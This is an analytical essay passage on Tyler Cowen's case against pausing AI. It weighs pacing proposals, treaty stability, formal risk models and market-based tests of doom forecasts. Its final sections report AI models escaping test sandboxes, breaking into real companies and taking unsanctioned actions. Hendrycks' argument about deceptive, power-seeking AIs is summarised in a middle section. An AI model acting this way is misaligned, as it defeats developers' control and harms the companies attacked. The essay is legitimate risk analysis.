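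His case against a pause is more specific than Cowen's. He argues that laboratories would spend a six-month pause preparing larger training runs to start when it ended, so it would delay AI progress by much less than six months. He also thinks the United States can slow down only so many times before it loses its lead, and that it should wait to do so until models are dangerous and researchers can make good use of the delay.

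Aschenbrenner also gives a better argument about treaties than Cowen's list of failing institutions. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and neither could gain a decisive advantage by secretly building more. When a technology is improving quickly, a country that cheats can soon overtake everyone who stopped. He thinks this is true of AI, so an agreement to halt development would be unstable even if governments signed it.

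Aschenbrenner puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over twenty years, and he describes himself as fairly optimistic. Cowen had given Wiblin the same figure for a far less severe event over a longer period, a nuclear exchange between two countries within thirty years.

Aschenbrenner also points out that Cowen had been agnostic a year earlier, when he said that forecasts of AGI made his head hurt and doubted that anyone could predict such a thing. Rapid progress then proved him wrong. Many of the people who did foresee it were worried about control, including Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI with several colleagues to found the AI company Anthropic. This is a reasonable criticism of Cowen's confidence that nobody can predict anything. It supports Aschenbrenner's own estimate only weakly, because predicting that larger models will perform better is a different skill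 from predicting whether they will escape control.

The plan is attractive because it could lower the risk without giving China time to catch up. But if the crash programme fails, a laboratory with a dangerous model that can't pass the audit must either release it or hold it back while China catches up, which is the dilemma Cowen started with.

### Slowing down in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, agreed that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He thought this had changed by September 2026, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly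 reduce the risk. Parekh (2026) reported in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon publicly agreed to slow down. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He agrees with Cowen about a halt but disagrees with him about slowing down. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his main announcement, which was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft.

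*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve future ones, and Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how long such waits would delay two milestones if companies kept to the waits throughout.

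| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During either wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. Both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) likened the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

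A company acting alone may have good reason to do no more. Roger Dearnaley, a reader who commented on StanislavKrym's post, supposed an 80% chance of things going right if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if only its rivals do. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, for the same reason as in Mowshowitz's example about America and China. A law could slow all American companies together, but Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation had largely stalled and that President Trump had dismissed calls for it. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, are more favourable to legislation. Cowen was wrong if he meant that nobody could slow AI at all, but nobody has yet slowed it enough to matter much.

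The audits Aschenbrenner called for have come further than his crash programme. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and he named METR, which grew out of the testing group that Aschenbrenner had recommended. On alignment, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

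### The American lead and the prospects for a deal

In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, a policy that Aschenbrenner praised in 2023 and that Amodei wants to keep. As long as these controls work, they make it harder for Chinese developers to use computing power to overtake American companies during a short delay. Chinese developers could still catch up by stealing a model, so a company that spends the delay improving its security may protect its lead.

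Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that America has other ways to restrain China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead allows. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The rivalry that Cowen treats as a reason not to wait is Lifland's reason to seek a deal.

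Some cooperation has proved possible. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The next round of talks was due in November. The governments did not agree to limit anything. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) called the summit "short on breakthroughs" and noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said the technology must develop under human control.

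Britain wants the G20 to go further when it takes over the presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out four aims for a "Manchester Compact": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the technology serves good purposes. The compact is still a proposal. None of its aims limits how fast AI is developed, which may make it easier for governments to accept. Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating also applies less to it, because reporting an accident doesn't put a country behind the way stopping development does.

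## What evidence has Cowen asked for since, and has it come?

Cowen's essay gives readers no way to check whether he is right about the danger. Since then, he has asked people who expect a catastrophe to support their view with a formal model of how it would happen and with bets in financial markets that would pay if they were right.

### The demand for a model

About a week after the essay, Cowen discussed *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and puts the chance of doom above 80%. Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems vary and compete, and that companies and armies under pressure will copy whichever perform best. He expects the winners to deceive people and gather power, because selfish traits usually help systems compete.

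In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen asked why Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments about natural selection when biology and economics have many formal models of such processes. He wanted a model that included two simple ideas. The first is that people choose which AI systems to keep, so for a while at least, AI will evolve to please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. The second comes from the economics of contracts. An employer who can't watch a worker can pay for results instead, which can produce ideal effort if the worker doesn't mind risk. A worker who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount. Cowen thought people could manage AI systems in the same way.

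*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, supports the first idea. It compares AI development to domestication and argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish traits when intelligent people do the selecting. But it accepts that superintelligent systems could be gravely dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without supervision. The contract idea has a similar limit, because paying for results works only while the employer can judge them and withhold the pay. A very capable system might fake the results or take what it wants.

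A toy model shows what a formal treatment would add. Suppose ruthless AI systems spread 10% faster per generation than honest ones because they earn more, but lose half a generation's copies whenever users catch them. If q is the chance of being caught, the ratio of ruthless to honest systems is multiplied by 1.10 − 0.5q each generation. If q is 10%, ruthless systems that start as 1% of the total make up 57% after a hundred generations. If q is 30%, they practically vanish. In this model, Cowen is right if q is above 20% and Hendrycks is right if it is below, so settling the question would require measuring q.

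Cowen widened his complaint in May 2023 on the podcast EconTalk. He said that people worried about Covid or climate change could point to models and test them against data, but that after some twenty years of serious talk about AI and existential risk, "there isn't a single model done". He said people worried about AI instead wrote very long pieces online that stacked up arguments and made readers anxious. The episode description in Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* adds that he thought they were too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk.

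Cowen's demand for a model fits poorly with his essay, which argues that nobody can foresee where AI leads. If that is true, a model of where it leads shouldn't persuade anyone. Perhaps he mainly wants models because building one makes people state their assumptions. That is a good reason, but it applies equally to people who expect AI to go well.

### The models that exist

Cowen was already exaggerating in 2023, because two years earlier the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had broken the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps held. His figures were 65% that people can build powerful AI agents, 80% that they have strong incentives to, 40% that aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, 65% that some misaligned agents seek power in damaging ways, 40% that this grows until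 humanity loses control, and 95% that the loss is an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) describes a similar formula by the writer Rohit Krishnan, who multiplies nine factors he assumes are independent.

These formulas let a critic say exactly which number is wrong. But each number is somebody's judgement, and neither formula shows how a catastrophe would develop over time.

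Economists have since built more familiar models. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asks how long a society should keep using a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can stop at any time and keep their gains. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain exceeds the expected loss, which is 1% × v. Jones sets v at 6 today, so the loss is 6% and people should continue. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

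How soon that happens depends on γ, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

In Jones's model, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become enormously rich when γ is 1, but stop using AI within five years when γ is 2. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives, because added years of life don't lose value the way added consumption does.

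In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare a wider range of futures, from extinction under a misaligned AI to extraordinary abundance. They find that even a small chance of extinction justifies large spending on alignment research, and that in some cases it would be best not to develop such AI at all.

Both models calculate how much risk the benefits of AI can justify, which is important to Cowen's recommendation. They don't meet his demand, because they take the probability of catastrophe as an input. A model of an epidemic predicts deaths from contact rates and infectiousness, which people can measure. A comparable model of AI would predict a loss of control from measurements such as how often systems deceive their users and how often the users notice. The economists' models don't support Cowen's side either, since they don't show that the probability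 of catastrophe is small.

### Why aren't the worriers short the market?

Cowen's other demand is easier to meet. He thinks people who expect a catastrophe should be ready to profit from a fall in share prices. One way is to short the market, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. The losses can be unlimited if prices rise. A put option is safer because the most its owner can lose is the price of the option. It gives the owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. Puts are cheap when the fixed price is far below the current one, or far "out of the money".

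*Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, lists ten answers Cowen had heard, and considered poor, to the question of whether someone had thought of shorting the market. Some people say they don't know how to short the market, or when the world will end. Others say they have made money on the chipmaker Nvidia, expect to make more, or own no shares anyway. Some doubt that a bet could help them, because a deceptive AI might strike suddenly, because money is useless if the world ends, or because life will be wonderful if it doesn't. The remaining two answers are to ask why they should have to gamble and whether the stock market foresaw Hitler. In the list itself, Cowen rebuts only the complaint about gambling, arguing that a pessimist who buys puts is hedging. He says that market prices offer "basically zero support" to predictions of doom, and that he has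 never heard anyone promise to study finance.

Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, after the journalist Tom Chivers objected that AI would probably make the economy boom, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and might kill everyone, which would make it pointless. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen replied that Chivers could hold mostly shares and still spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of public alarm, when Chivers could profit from the options well before everyone died. Cowen doesn't count investments in AI companies as evidence of belief, because they earn normal returns even if the investor's theory is wrong.

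Someone then objected that AI would control all infrastructure before any humans started to worry. Cowen's reply, in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), is his best point in the exchange. He notes that the objector is already worried, and asks why that person is so convinced now if the coming evidence won't convince anyone else.

He adds that if the world ends suddenly, someone who bought puts out of savings has lost nothing, because they would never have spent the money. That is true, but it weakens his test, because if neither the cost nor the payout matters in a sudden extinction, the risk of one shouldn't affect how many puts people buy. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a put at 70 costs 1. If the index falls to 40, the put pays 30, so it is a fair bet when the chance of such a fall is one in thirty. Two people who agree on that chance, assuming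 no sudden extinction, should buy the same number of puts, even if one estimates the risk of sudden extinction at 1% and the other at 50%.

Puts can also pay for the wrong reason.

| What happens | Does a put on the stock market pay? |
|---|---|
| AI brings a boom and people stay in control | No |
| AI brings a boom, then kills everyone without warning | No |
| AI causes visible disasters, then kills everyone | Yes, for a while |
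| AI causes visible disasters and people recover | Yes |
| AI disappoints investors and share prices collapse | Yes |

In the last case the owner profits because AI was weaker than the worriers thought. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, makes this point about their whole view. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this might lead to extinction, but only the first belief matters much to an ordinary investor. For an investor, he says, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He reports that the investment advice they gave him was mostly to buy, including call options, which pay if the market rises sharply, though he finds it a little embarrassing that this looks so much like an optimist's advice. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints an earlier version of the reply under the heading "The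 end times portfolio is long".

Cowen's challenge works against people who expect years of visible, worsening AI disasters. They should probably own some put options, and if they don't, it is fair to ask why. The challenge doesn't work against people who expect a boom followed by a sudden loss of control, though they should still explain to him how they know.

Cowen himself told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he doesn't bet on things. When Patel asked where asset prices reflected Cowen's prediction that nuclear weapons would one day cost $50,000, Cowen said that an index of expected market volatility would go up at some point, "probably not soon". He was talking about a danger centuries away, so his not betting is easier to excuse than it would be if he expected doom by 2035.

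### The interest-rate test

People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, whether or not they could ever collect on a bet. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. A standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ is the same as in Jones's model, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Borrowers must offer a better return to attract savings when people are impatient, when they expect to be richer later, or when they may not live to spend the money. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 1% + 1 × 2% + 0% = 3%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% raises it to 8%.

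The prospect of a boom also raises the rate, so the test still works if believers in powerful AI expect good times first. It also offers a bet that can pay before any catastrophe. A bond that promises $100 in thirty years is worth about $41 at an interest rate of 3% and $10 at 8%, so someone who shorted such bonds would profit as soon as other investors came to share the fear. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023. They concluded that investors expected neither an AI boom nor an AI catastrophe within the next few decades.

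That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks both that markets are efficient and that extinction is likely soon. It has much less bearing on moderate estimates of extinction risk, as the formula shows when ρ is 1% and γ is 1.

| Expectation | Growth | Yearly chance of extinction | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| 5% chance of extinction over 20 years | 2% | 0.26% | 3.3% |
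| AI adds half a point to growth | 2.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 50% chance of extinction over 20 years | 2% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| AI boom | 10% | 0% | 11% |

Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5% over twenty years would move the rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Government borrowing or a change in how much people save for retirement could easily hide that. Low rates are therefore evidence against Hendrycks's 80%, if he expects doom within a few decades, but they hardly help distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 5% risk, which is a large difference for a policy about human extinction.

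### How Cowen's own view of AI has moved

In January 2023, before GPT-4 came out, Cowen told Jon Baskin of *The Point* that he had never been convinced AI would destroy the world. His reasons were that AI doesn't interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do such a thing, and that it doesn't think and is only "a predictive language model". He had linked to the interview by February, in Marginal Revolution's *My Progress Studies conversation with Jon Baskin of The Point* (2023).

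He has changed his mind about the technology. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), he called OpenAI's new model o3 AGI and said he meant it "seriously". In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said he didn't mind if others refused to use the term, but that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He didn't expect share prices to move much. Hethought AGI was "not much of a social event per se", because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

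His expectations for society have changed much less. He told Patel in 2024 that AI would bring back the early twentieth century's pace of change, mostly for the better but with a lot of chaos. He doubted that billions of copies of an AI would matter as much as the quality of the best one and how well it fitted into human systems, which have their own bottlenecks. He added that more intelligence may not be enough to solve some scientific problems. In a conversation with Joel Hellermark of the AI company Sana, he suggested that office workers who finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes take the remaining time as leisure, which economic statistics don't record.

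By May 2026, Cowen expected human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2% to about 2.5% a year, according to the description of his talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). The host of a Cato Institute podcast remarked that most economists would call half a point a big effect. The extra growth would make people about 63% richer after a century than they would otherwise be, but only 5% richer after ten years.

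Two months later Cowen signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) names him among the signatories, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) summarises the warning. He can consistently think this far larger effect possible and still expect half a point.

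It is less clear whether he can expect half a point and remain a radical agnostic. His essay left room for short-run predictions, and half a point could be the median of a very wide range, but it can't be the average. If there is a 10% chance that AI adds ten points to growth and a 90% chance that it adds half a point, the average gain is 1.45 points. Cowen also bases the forecast on a specific account of how AI will spread through society. That account may well be right, but in March 2023 he told the pessimists that nobody could give one.

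Patel also asked what would have to be different for Cowen to see AI risk as the main issue of the age. Cowen said it was already one of the main ones, and that he might think differently if international cooperation were very possible or if no other country could make progress on AI. Neither condition concerns whether people can control the systems they build, so it is hard to say how a model or a market price could have changed his mind.

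### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In his August posts, Cowen suspected that the worriers found "$100 billion in added cyber costs" too mundane to be interesting. AI systems were breaking into real companies that summer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including the attack on Hugging Face. It also quoted a researcher who said that models from several developers had, without being asked, hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies.

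These incidents refute Cowen's 2023 reasons for dismissing the danger, because a model that can break into a company's computers can do harm in the world. They also show that developers can lose control of a system during a test, and that a model can take harmful actions nobody requested. They do not show that an AI could defeat a determined effort to shut it down, or that any AI has plans of its own that last beyond a task.

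The more surprising the incidents would be in a world where AI turns out fine, the more they should raise someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose they had a 90% chance of happening in a world on course for catastrophe and a 60% chance in any other. Someone who began with a 10% risk should then raise their estimate to about 14%. If the chance in other worlds were only 20%, the estimate should rise to 33%. Such incidents seem fairly likely whenever developers test capable systems behind imperfect security, which favours the smaller increase.

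Several researchers went much further in September. Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within a decade, and said there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. The researcher Fortune quoted on the break-ins complained that the field has only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In October the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the risk at about 50%, with no time limit. Irving (2026) argues in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the answers will come too late.

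None of them offered a formal model, but Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies, which is better evidence of sincerity than buying a few thousand dollars of puts. Sincere people can be wrong, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to work on its safety. But these researchers have seen the systems and the methods for controlling them first-hand, and most stock traders haven't. On whether anyone knows how to align a superintelligence, Hubinger's answer should count for more than the price of a put.
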